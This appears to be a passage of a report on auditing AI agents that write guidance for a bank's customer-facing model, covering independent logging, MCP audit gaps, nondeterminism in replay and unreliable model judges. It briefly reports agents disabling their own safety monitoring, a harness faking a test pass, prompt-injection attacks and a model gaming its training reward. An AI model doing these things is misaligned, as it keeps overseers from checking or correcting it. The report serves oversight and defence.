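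Records can also be unintentionally incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. When Dai and colleagues ran it unmodified, it rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs, and the logs, though accurate, gave no sign that anything was missing.

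A system like version B could easily develop this kind of gap. If a check rejects the generator's guidance and the generator tries again, the software may save only the version that passed. The generator would then appear to an auditor to have made no mistakes.

Careful reading is not a reliable way to detect an altered log. When Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 logs, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, working in groups of three and deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. The bank's 42 reviewers would probably miss many such alterations too, so their work cannot replace a check on the log itself.

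The researchers detected alterations to the harness's log by keeping a second log with a program that the harness did not control. This program recorded all the traffic between the harness and the model, the processes the agent started and the files it changed. The researchers then compared the two logs. Anything only in the second log had been omitted from the harness's log, and anything only in the harness's log had been invented or changed. In one set of tests, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the figures may not carry over to a bank.

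The method suits generated guidance, though, because the guidance crosses the boundary between software and model twice, once when the generator produces it and again when the acting model reads it. A separate program at that boundary would record it both times. The model's provider may also have a copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the second log exactly.

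The second log also has to cover the bank's other systems. In one test, the harness changed a fail to a pass before the model saw the result, so the false result also appeared in the record of the model's traffic. The researchers caught the change only because they had separately recorded how the test program ended. If faulty software gave the generator the wrong payment history, the bank would need its account system's records to discover the error.

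Zhao and colleagues describe an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes verification and shows three emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the log did not cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor needs another record to determine which happened, but she knows that she cannot use the log to support a claim about every email.

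They also prove that confirming such a claim takes more evidence than disproving it. One well-documented violation would disprove "every customer who mentioned an illness in September got a referral". To confirm it, an auditor needs independent evidence that would have exposed any missing case, because a log with a bad case left out can look identical to one from a month with no bad cases. The bank could at least compare the number of replies its messaging system sent with the number of guidance records. If there were 1,000,000 replies and 999,940 records, it would know that 60 records were missing.

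A bank might deliberately leave gaps in its logs, keeping full records only for cases that its software flagged as risky, to limit the personal data it holds. An investigator could study those cases but could not learn how often the generator had overlooked an illness, since an overlooked illness would not raise a flag. If the bank cannot keep full records of every case, keeping a random sample of all cases alongside the flagged ones would be more useful, provided that the sample is not chosen by the agent or by staff whom the records might embarrass.

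### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit files and run commands may also be able to edit its own log or switch it off. It could do so without intending to hide anything, for example by deleting a log file to free up disk space. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

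The log therefore needs to be written by a program the agent cannot stop and stored on a system the agent has no password for. In one set of tests, Dai and colleagues also blocked every network connection except the one through their logging program, so the agent could not reach the model or anything else without being recorded. The logging program can record each action before allowing it, and block the action if it cannot record it. The delay can be small. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, which checks tool calls before they run and keeps signed, hash-chained records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call.

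Few products seem to work this way. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept an append-only log, but the same software wrote it, and the other 13 kept no such log.

### The gap in the Model Context Protocol

A complete record often has to combine logs from several companies' software. Many agents reach tools and data through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a shared standard that Anthropic released in 2024. The bank's assistant might use it to read account records from one supplier's system and book an appointment in another's. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026), the software engineer Duraphe argued that MCP had improved control over which systems an agent can use but still lacked built-in standards for tracing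 and logging. Without them, a company may struggle to find out what its agent did.

MCP's maintainers know that audit trails are a problem. In March, Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP roadmap* (2026) listed them among the difficulties that companies were running into. It called this area of work the least defined of its four priorities and said most of the solutions would probably be optional extensions. A new roadmap followed in August with five priorities, including agent identity, but its listed deliverables do not include audit trails, according to WorkOS's *MCP's 2026 roadmap makes enterprise readiness a top priority* (2026). WorkOS sells login services to companies that use MCP, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps, though not this one in particular.

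According to its release notes, July's version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecates the Logging feature, which will keep working for at least a year. This loss is limited, because the feature let a tool's server send log messages to the agent's software and was never an audit trail. The new version also removes sessions, so an investigator can no longer use a session number to group the requests that belong to one case. The name of the tool now travels in the request's header, where a company's gateway can read it easily, but a gateway that logged only headers would still miss the arguments, such as whose account the agent opened.

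A Model Context Protocol proposal, now final, sets out how a request can carry a trace identifier, a code that both sides can write in their logs. If the bank and its supplier both use it, an investigator can match the assistant's request for an account record with the supplier's entry for the same request. But the proposal covers only the identifier's format, and sending one is optional. It neither requires either side to keep a log nor specifies what a log should contain. For now, the bank has to set those requirements in its supplier contracts, including a duty to keep the data each tool returned for as long as the bank keeps its own records.

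## Whether the same guidance can be produced again

The record for the bank's customer includes a temperature and a seed so that an investigator can try to run the generator again. Even if she gives the same model the same message, account record and standing prompt, she may well not get "treat as vulnerable, offer no new credit, refer to specialist" back word for word. The rule in version A doesn't have this problem, because a person wrote it once and nobody has to generate it again.

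### Random sampling

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The *temperature* sets how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, it picks a token with a probability of 30% about 30% of the time, and at zero it always picks the most likely token. The *seed* is the starting point for the random numbers used to pick tokens, so the same seed should lead to the same picks as long as the probabilities stay the same.

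Random picks can change a decision as well as its wording. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. At a temperature of 1, the label changed with the seed for 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, probably because it is unclear whether answering them does any harm. If guidance behaves the same way, it will vary most for the customers the bank wanted a generator for, those in unusual or ambiguous circumstances.

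Setting the temperature to zero removes the random picks, but in Larsen's tests the label still changed for 4.9% to 12% of prompts. Some of these changes happened because the model that assigned the labels was inconsistent. Most of the rest probably came from the way computers add numbers.

### How other people's requests change a sum

A computer stores most numbers to a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

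(1,230 + 4) + 4 → 1,230 + 4 → 1,230

1,230 + (4 + 4) → 1,230 + 8 → 1,240

Rounding removes each 4 in the first line, but in the second line the two 4s are added together first, which makes them large enough to change the result. The same thing happens on real chips, although they keep more digits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) added 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders, using a 16-bit number format common in language models, and got two different answers.

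A model performs billions of additions for each token, and their order depends on what else the server is doing. A server processes several people's requests together in a *batch* to use its chips efficiently, and the software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identified this as the main reason that model services give varying answers at a temperature of zero. The lab rejected the usual explanation, that a chip's many processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests, it produces the same results. But our investigator cannot recreate that set, because she would need to know how many other requests the server was handling at 10:14:07 and how that number changed as the generator wrote each token.

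Rounding changes the text only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so the software picked "have" instead, and the model continued a different sentence from there. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared runs of the same requests and found that hundreds of tokens often matched before the first difference, but that the texts usually had almost nothing in common after it. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because a slight change in the probabilities can change which token a given random number selects.

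### One prompt, 1,000 times

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Further differences appeared later.

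The researchers then replaced the code for the model's additions with *batch-invariant* code, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With this code, all 1,000 answers were identical. The researchers measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, by generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens. This took 26 seconds with the ordinary code, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version therefore took 61.5% longer than the ordinary code, which means that throughput fell by 38%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) instead says that throughput fell by 61.5% and that both tests used the smaller model.

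The counts also show how likely an investigator would be to get the same text again. If text i appears with frequency pᵢ, two independent runs both produce it with probability pᵢ². The chance that they match on any text is the sum of these squares. No frequency is larger than the highest one, p_max, and the frequencies add up to 1, so

p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈₀² ≤ p_max × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀) = p_max

The most common of the 80 texts appeared 78 times, or in 7.8% of runs. The chance that two runs would produce the same text is therefore at most 7.8%, and could be as low as 1.7%.

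The result would have been very different for a short text. Version B's guidance is about 15 tokens long, and any answer that stopped before token 103 would have matched in all 1,000 runs. If each token has a small chance p of changing, the chance of at least one change in a text of L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one difference is 1.5% for 15 tokens and 63% for 1,000. Short guidance is therefore much easier to reproduce than a long policy with Python functions, such as Sapien's. But the first difference could come much earlier with another prompt, since it depends on where the near-ties fall. Many models also reason at length before they answer, so a generator that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its 15 tokens of guidance could diverge at any of those 2,000 tokens before the guidance begins.

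Some of these differences would not matter to an auditor, such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City", which are both correct. In guidance, though, a single token can change "offer a referral" to "consider a referral". *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?* (2025) warns that a model may turn the same written policy into configuration files with different settings, so two machines on one network could end up with different password rules. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) report that for two of 188 requests that each called for a software function, the model produced a different function call when only the batch changed.

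### Changes of hardware

Replaying a case on different equipment adds further variation. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. With the usual 16-bit numbers, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of maths problems differed across the set-ups. Its accuracy on a harder set of 30 problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. With more precise 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% of the answers to the first set differed, but the model needed about twice the memory and time.

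Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested three models on three types of chip. Depending on the model and the test, the model's text differed between at least one pair of chips for 31% to 100% of problems. The researchers then fixed the order of additions in the part of the model that does most of the arithmetic. After this change, all texts matched across the three chips in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and the text for only one problem differed in the other.

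A bank that runs its own generator can keep a machine of the original type for audits. If it rents the generator from a provider, it may not know which chips it ran on when it produced the guidance. *CoRun* (2026) reports that repeated runs of hosted models with supposedly deterministic settings have produced gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst scores on a task.

### Making the output repeatable

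Batch-invariant code slows down every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues showed this with SGLang, a widely used program for running models. With 11 ordinary requests, it produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch switched to the slower code and the speed fell to 415.

Their own system, LLM-42, released in January 2026, lets the model generate tokens in the usual way and then checks them. A second pass recalculates the latest tokens in a group of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If the tokens all match, the system releases them. Otherwise, it keeps those before the first mismatch, uses the second pass's token at that point and continues from there. When one request in 11 had to be repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, within 3% of the ordinary speed. When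 every request had to be repeatable, it discarded and regenerated at most 11% of tokens in the main tests. It was also faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other.

This would suit a bank that wants repeatable guidance but doesn't mind some variation in its replies, because the operator can turn the check on for individual requests. In the prototype, however, each check briefly pauses every request on the server, including those from other customers.

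Besides varying the batch size, a server may read a long prompt in several pieces or reuse calculations from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another common program, gave identical results under these changes. With the model Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. With Gemma3-4B, all four failed some tests of every kind, and vLLM's mode failed to give identical results in any of the 90 comparisons that split a prompt differently. A bank that had switched on a "deterministic" setting might not discover that its results could still vary until a replay failed.

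Vosti, released in September 2026, fixes the order of additions for a given model and machine, and comes with a computer-checked proof that the server's scheduling and stored calculations cannot change the result. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated tokens between 1.36 and 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than either program's ordinary mode. It also read prompts more slowly than both. That could add substantial processing time for version B, whose generator reads a standing prompt, a message and an account record to write one line.

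Qi and colleagues reduced the slowdown further in November by protecting only the chosen request and giving it a fixed amount of space in the batch. One version increased response time by 0.5% to 0.8% over an ordinary set-up. But it guarantees the same output only when the batch size is the same in both runs, so the bank would have to fix and record that size.

None of these methods improves the guidance. As Qin and colleagues point out, a program that returned the same meaningless token every time would also be deterministic. If the generated guidance fails to account for a customer's illness, every replay will reproduce that omission.

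### From the guidance to the reply

When the generator's wording changes, the acting model receives a different prompt, which can change the probabilities throughout its reply. A rounding difference alone can change a token only when the top candidates are almost equally likely. The acting model has rounding differences too, so its reply can vary even when the guidance is identical. If the generator repeats its guidance 90% of the time, and the acting model repeats its reply to identical guidance 90% of the time, both texts will match in only 81% of replays. Each further piece of guidance written during the task lowers that percentage.

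Even if investigators give the acting model the logged guidance, they still have to decide what counts as a match. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on invented financial cases. On one set of 50 cases about faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. The runs used the provider's default temperature, so random sampling may explain much of the variation.

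In one of these cases, a trade had a negative price. All three runs ended with the decision to quarantine the record, but only the first called the tool for referring the problem to a person. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have concluded that the agent had behaved the same way each time. The same could easily happen at the bank, where every replay might refuse the overdraft but only some offer the referral.

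The number of replays also affects the measured consistency. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs will all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%, and eight runs with probability 43%. A bank that tested its generator three times per case would therefore report better consistency than one that tested the same generator eight times.

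### When the original system has gone

Even deterministic code can reproduce the guidance only with the same model. Vosti's guarantee covers one set of weights on one combination of software and hardware. If the provider retires version 3.2 of the generator before the customer complains, the seed in her record is useless. The investigator could send her message to version 4, but the result would only show what version 4 does. A bank that uses an open-weight model can store a copy of the weights and the software. A bank that rents a model depends on the provider to keep the old version running, and would need a contract that requires this.

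A prompt can also change without anyone editing it. The standard template for the model Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the instructions. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, the change of date made answers differ between chips on up to 37.6% of problems. The differences disappeared once the researchers held the date constant. If an investigator at the bank used the template in November to rebuild the prompt for a September case, the prompt would contain the wrong date. She could avoid this by using a stored copy of the exact text that the generator received.

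Outside data, such as the account record, changes too. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the investigator supplies the original results. If a live rerun produces different guidance, the generator may be inconsistent, or the account may simply have changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that reproducing an agent's failure requires controlling, replaying or at least logging everything random in the run, and that current testing tools give limited support for this.

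### What the guidance was and what it would have been

The investigator needs only the stored text to find out what guidance the customer's case received. Regenerating the guidance on request is a poor substitute, because a bank that had discarded the original might produce a different text most of the time, and nobody could tell which attempts matched it.

However, replay can help to check the stored text for entries that were false when the software wrote them, which a hash chain cannot detect. With deterministic code and the original system, an auditor could run the generator on the logged inputs and compare the result with the logged guidance. A mismatch would be good evidence of a fault in the log or the set-up. With ordinary code, it would be very weak evidence, since two runs of the Feynman prompt would have differed at least 92% of the time even without a fault.

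The investigator also needs replay to find out what guidance a different message would have produced. The customer might ask whether she would have been offered a referral if she had written more fluently, or whether a man with the same arrears and illness would have got one. No log contains the answer, because nobody sent those messages, so somebody has to change the original message and run the generator on the new version.

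Deterministic code makes this comparison easier to interpret, because any difference in the guidance must come from the change to the message. But a single pair of runs can still mislead. If two possible wordings of the guidance were almost equally likely, an extra comma in the message might have changed the guidance as much as the customer's sex did. It is safer to run each message many times, at the temperature the bank uses for real customers, and compare how often each one leads to a given recommendation. Suppose the generator recommends a referral in 95 of 100 runs for the original message and 60 of 100 for the altered one. The gap is 35 percentage points, with a standard error of about five, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

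This method works with ordinary code as long as the original model, prompt and settings are still available. For questions about other customers, a model's retirement is therefore a bigger problem than rounding differences. To prepare, the bank could run a standard set of altered messages through each generator before the provider withdraws it, and keep the results.

The other customer's data can also cause difficulties. If the altered message mentions a bereavement, the generator may try to look up the bereavement team's calendar, which it never opened in the original case. Khatchadourian warns that a stored list of tool results is not enough when the agent makes a new request, and that the test needs a rule for handling one. The investigator would have to supply a plausible calendar, and her finding would depend partly on what she put in it.

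## Checking afterwards whether guidance was right and was followed

Even if the bank has kept complete records and nobody disputes them, the customer's message, the guidance and the reply may not settle the matter. The investigator still has to decide whether "treat as vulnerable, offer no new credit, refer to specialist" was the right guidance for this customer, and whether it affected what the acting model wrote.

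### Two sources of harm

Let g be the probability that the guidance is wrong, h the probability that a case with wrong guidance ends in harm, and d the probability that the acting model causes harm despite good guidance. Then

harm rate = gh + (1 − g)d

If g is 2%, h is 50% and d is 1%, the harm rate is

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0100 + 0.0098 = 1.98%

Wrong guidance and failures by the acting model contribute almost equally. In 10,000 cases, the expected numbers are:

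| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong guidance | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Good guidance | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| All cases | 198 | 9,802 | 10,000 |

An auditor who does not have the guidance can see only the bottom row, which gives her one equation with three unknowns. Suppose the bank installs an acting model that follows guidance more closely, so that h rises to 90% and d falls to 0.2%. The harm rate is now 2.00%, so anyone who only counts harmful cases will think nothing has changed, even though wrong guidance now accounts for nine-tenths of the harm. Halving the share of wrong guidance would cut the harm rate to 1.1%, while halving the acting model's own failures would cut it only to 1.9%. Without the guidance, the bank could easily spend its money improving the acting model instead of the model that writes the guidance.

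With the guidance, the auditor can sort the cases into the table's rows. In the original example, a random sample of 3,000 would include about 60 cases of wrong guidance, so she could estimate g at between roughly 1.5% and 2.5%. Her estimate of h would be much less precise, between about 37% and 63%, because it rests on those 60 cases alone. She could not use complaints instead of the random sample, because half of the wrong guidance in this example harmed nobody and so would draw no complaints, though it could cause harm with a more obedient acting model.

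### A standard for judging the guidance

These counts depend on somebody deciding which guidance was wrong. That requires a fixed standard that takes precedence over the generator, such as "guidance for a customer in arrears who mentions illness must rule out new credit and include a referral". The bank needs to write the standard before the case arises, because one written after a complaint could be fitted to whatever the generator had done. If the standard doesn't cover a case, the auditor can report only that nobody had decided what the guidance should be.

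For enforced policies, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, from May 2026, proposes an exact criterion called *mutual entailment*. Let N be the source text in ordinary language, such as a user's request or a regulation, and P the formal policy made from it. The policy is correct if, in every state the system can reach,

N permits an action ⇔ P permits it

The policy is too loose if P permits something that N does not, and too strict if N permits something that P blocks. Conseca's policy for Alice was too loose about recipients and too strict about subject lines.

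The paper concedes that nobody can check this criterion directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous at every level. An automated check can only give a probable answer. Somebody has to define terms the source leaves unexplained, such as which data are "sensitive" or which websites are trusted. It is unclear whether tighter formats for requests and policies would make the check reliable enough to be worth having. The paper says any tool that translates text into policy should come with a limit on how far the two can diverge.

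An auditor can still use the criterion, because one action on which the text and the policy clearly disagree is enough to show that the policy is wrong. A policy that meets the criterion could still be flawed, because the criterion compares it only with its source. If the bank's instructions overlooked illness, a policy that matched them would overlook it too. The criterion also hardly applies to "treat as vulnerable", which neither permits nor forbids any definite action.

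### Policies with proofs

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, replace part of this judgment with a mathematical proof. The operator states a security requirement in ordinary language. A model writes a Python function that will allow or deny the agent's actions, and also writes formal constraints that the function must meet. The system asks the user about any ambiguities and runs automatically generated tests. It then passes the function and the constraints to Nagini, a program that proves properties of Python code. Nagini has to prove a statement of the form

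{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if the conditions C_pre hold before the function p runs, p will finish and the conditions C_post will hold afterwards. For the bank, C_pre might be that the number of missed payments is zero or more, and C_post might be that p has denied new credit if the number is two or more. A proof covers every possible number, including those that tests would miss. If the proof fails, the model uses Nagini's error report to revise its work.

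The proof does not cover how the constraints were written. If the model wrote "three or more" in C_post, Nagini would verify the function against the wrong rule. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the constraints by hand. When no user is available, the system resolves ambiguities by choosing the most plausible interpretation. The proof doesn't cover the function's inputs either. At runtime, a model reads the agent's text and fills in values such as the number of missed payments. If the model enters one missed payment for a customer who has missed two, the proved function will allow the credit.

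In one benchmark, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded against undefended agents, depending on the model, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. But a much simpler defence, asking a model whether the agent was complying with the policy, also stopped every attack. VeriGuard usually interfered less with legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the simpler defence. The researchers also added VeriGuard's components one at a time, and successful attacks fell to zero before they added the proof, so this benchmark cannot measure how much safety the proof adds.

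On a second benchmark, made up of web tasks, 5% to 9% of the actions that VeriGuard blocked were legitimate. The most likely causes are wrong constraints or inputs. An auditor of such a system could therefore spend less time on the code and more time comparing the constraints with the bank's standard and the inputs with the log.

### Labels that an auditor can recompute

Developers often train models on pairs of responses labeled to show which is better. A model judge usually picks the better response in one step, which leaves no intermediate decisions to inspect. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, October 2026) splits this judgment into several steps. A model first assigns each prompt one of ten topics and answers nine yes/no questions, such as whether the prompt asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight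 handwritten rules turn the topic and answers into a verdict on each response. For example, a refusal is "justified" if the topic is sensitive and the prompt asks for a method or steps. A fixed ranking of verdicts then decides which response wins.

Because the system stores the model's answers, anyone can recompute a label without calling a model. Lyu and Rahmani did this for all 465 labels in their training set and got the same results. They could also check the rules exhaustively, since ten topics and nine yes/no answers allow only 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 combinations. Rules with different verdicts never applied to the same combination, and 476 combinations had no rule. An auditor can list those gaps in advance, but cannot do so for a generator that writes free-form guidance.

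The stored answers may still be wrong. Six people annotated 200 prompts, and the researchers compared the model's answers with the most common human one. Every valid answer matched on whether a prompt had a fictional setting, but 76% matched on whether it asked for steps. On the question about steps, the model wrongly answered yes 43 times and never wrongly answered no. Such errors could make an unnecessary refusal look justified.

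For eight prompts, the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of answering the questions. All eight were among the 22 prompts that the researchers had marked as both harmful and about self-harm. The model therefore failed on more than a third of a particularly sensitive group, which the overall success rate of 96% does not show. The bank's auditor would likewise have good reason to check ill and bereaved customers separately.

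The labels also depended on which model answered the questions. When GLM-4.5-Air answered the questions about the prompt, 409 of the 465 labels stayed the same, 46 were reversed and 10 disappeared because no rule applied. Each version of a label could still be reproduced exactly from its own records.

The bank could copy this design by having a model record "missed payments: two; illness: yes; bereavement: no" and letting fixed rules choose the guidance. An auditor could then recompute the guidance without running a model, and check "illness: yes" against the customer's message. However, the guidance could not account for any circumstance the bank's questions did not cover. Lyu and Rahmani did not test whether such records help people find more mistakes.

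### How reliably model judges apply a written policy

With a million cases a day, the bank would probably ask a model to compare each piece of guidance with its standard. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested models on a similar task. Each model read a record of an agent's actions and a written policy, then judged whether the agent behaved safely. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction, so the models were clearly using the policy. But rewrites that changed only the policy's structure, not its meaning, affected the verdicts about as strongly.

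The judge's verdict can also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled about 2.46 million replies under three wordings of its instructions. All three labels agreed for 75.1% of replies. Agreement was 80.2% for plain compliance but 48.3% for safely redirecting the user, the label closest to the bank's referral. The judge saw only the reply, not the user's request, which probably made these distinctions harder. A larger judge with the full record would probably do better.

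The verdict can also depend on which judge is used. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges often disagreed about the same input, and that how much they disagreed varied with the safety criterion.

A bank with customers in several languages may also find that an automated judge scores the same answer differently when the policy is written in another language. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested three such judges on chatbot answers to questions about asylum, using the same policy in English and in Farsi. Glider's scores for the same answer differed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which chatbot had written the answer. GPT-5-nano's pass-or-fail verdicts differed in 10% to 21% of cases.

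The third judge, FlowJudge, changed its score by that much in at most 3.3% of cases. It also gave nearly everything a high score, so its stability may only reflect leniency. Lyu and Rahmani cite similar evidence that two judges in commercial use gave highly repeatable verdicts but were severely biased by an answer's position. An auditor therefore can't conclude from consistency alone that a judge is right.

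Even a fairly accurate judge can badly misstate g. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong guidance and wrongly flags 5% of good guidance. With g at 2%, it will flag

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

of cases, and only about a quarter of those will really have wrong guidance. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for this:

g = (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%

But if she believes that the judge wrongly flags 6% of good guidance, the same formula gives 0.8%. An error of one percentage point in the judge's false-flag rate would more than halve her estimate, and a harmless rewrite of the policy might shift that rate by more. She therefore needs people to read a random sample of both flagged and unflagged cases, and to repeat this whenever the bank changes the judge, its instructions or the standard. She could also run the judge with several equivalent wordings of the standard and send people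 the cases where its verdicts differ, though this would miss errors that the judge makes under every wording.

### Whether the guidance changed the reply

Even when the guidance was right and the reply followed it, the acting model might have written the same reply without the guidance. This matters if the bank wants to rely on its generator in future. It also matters when both the guidance and the reply were bad, because the acting model might have left out the referral anyway. The formula for the harm rate counts such cases under wrong guidance, even if the guidance didn't cause the harm.

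It is easier to check whether an agent followed a policy when the policy is enforced, because a blocked call has no effect. Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard with and without blocking. When it only notified the agent of the policy it had violated and prompted it for a new plan, attacks still succeeded in 11.9% of cases on average, and in 33.3% when the attacker had hidden instructions in outside content. Almost none succeeded when VeriGuard also blocked the suspicious tool call.

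To test whether advisory guidance changed the acting model's replies, an auditor can copy the stored prompt, remove the guidance from the copy, and run the model many times on each version. If 96 of 100 replies offer a referral with the guidance and 94 of 100 do without it, the guidance had little effect on referrals, even though nearly every reply complied with it. If only 20 of 100 do without it, the effect was large. Both prompts must include the bank's standing rules, or the test will measure the effect of those rules too.

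Huang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for their advisory guardian, GuardAdvisor, using GPT-4o-mini as the acting model and another model to choose the better reply. On harmless messages that raised concerns about honesty, the judging model chose the reply with GuardAdvisor's advice 68.8% of the time and the reply without it 28.0% of the time. On messages with typing errors and similar noise, it also chose the reply with advice more often, by 63.1% to 34.3%. But when GPT-4o wrote the advice for the noisy messages, it chose the reply without advice more often, by 59.1% to 39.5%. Advice can therefore influence an acting model and make its replies worse. These averages over many messages do not show what the advice did in any one case.

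A customer who complains received one particular reply, and repeated runs may never reproduce it. Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ADVISD*, published in September, use a method that works on the recorded reply itself. They train a small advisor model to guide a larger acting model through tasks such as booking flights. If the larger model already searches for flights reliably but guesses the passenger's identity number, advice about searching changes nothing, while advice to look up the number may save the booking. To choose which advice to learn from, the system calculates how probable the recorded response is with the advice in the prompt and without it. If the response y has T tokens, the score is

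c = (1/T) × Σₜ [log π(yₜ | with advice) − log π(yₜ | without advice)]

Here π is the probability that the scoring model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. A score of zero means the advice made no difference to the prediction on average. At a score of 0.1, a typical token is about 1.1 times as probable with the advice as without it. Over a 50-token reply, these increases multiply, so the whole reply is about 150 times as probable.

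Any extra text in a prompt will shift the probabilities a little, so Agrawal and colleagues also needed a threshold. They replaced the real advice with advice from unrelated tasks, calculated the same score many times, and used the magnitude that 95% of those scores stayed within. The system treats real advice as having made a difference only if its score, positive or negative, exceeds that threshold in magnitude. An auditor could do the same with guidance from unrelated cases. She would also want to check whether the score was positive or negative, because a strongly negative score means the reply was less likely with the guidance, which might happen if the acting model departed from it.

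The average can hide a large change in the part of a reply that matters most. Suppose the guidance raises the probability of the word "referral" from 5% to 60% in a 50-token reply and leaves the probabilities of the other 49 tokens unchanged. The score is log(12)/50, or about 0.05, which is about the same as if every token had become 5% more probable. An auditor should therefore look at the tokens separately, especially those that express the decision.

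*ADVISD* offers only indirect evidence that the score works. Advisors trained on the advice it selected did 2.5 to 4.9 points better on two benchmarks than advisors trained on the same number of randomly chosen pieces. This suggests the score tracks a real difference between pieces of advice, but the researchers designed it for training and did not test it as an audit tool. The small advisor also does the scoring, because the commercial acting models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, do not have to reveal their probabilities. The score is therefore the advisor's estimate of how the advice affected a different model.

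A bank that runs its own acting model could use that model's probabilities without generating any text. Random sampling would then not affect the result, and rounding differences would usually be small. The score still cannot show that the generator left out advice it should have given. If the advisor produced no advice, the two prompts are identical and the score is always zero, so Agrawal and colleagues had to handle those cases separately. The bank's auditor would likewise need the fixed standard to find guidance that left out the referral.

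### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

The log also contains the generator's rationale, "Customer reports a long illness and is in arrears". This may not be what led to the guidance, because the same model wrote the rationale, and it can give a plausible reason whether or not that reason had any effect.

Huang and colleagues saw an obvious failure of this kind while training GuardAdvisor. At first, they rewarded the model for using the same keywords as a reference answer, so it could earn a high reward for labelling a message "harmful" while its explanation argued that the message was harmless. They then replaced the keyword score with a model judge. GuardAdvisor gets no reward unless the judge finds that its answer has exactly one valid label, that the label is correct, and that the explanation agrees with both the label and the reference explanation.

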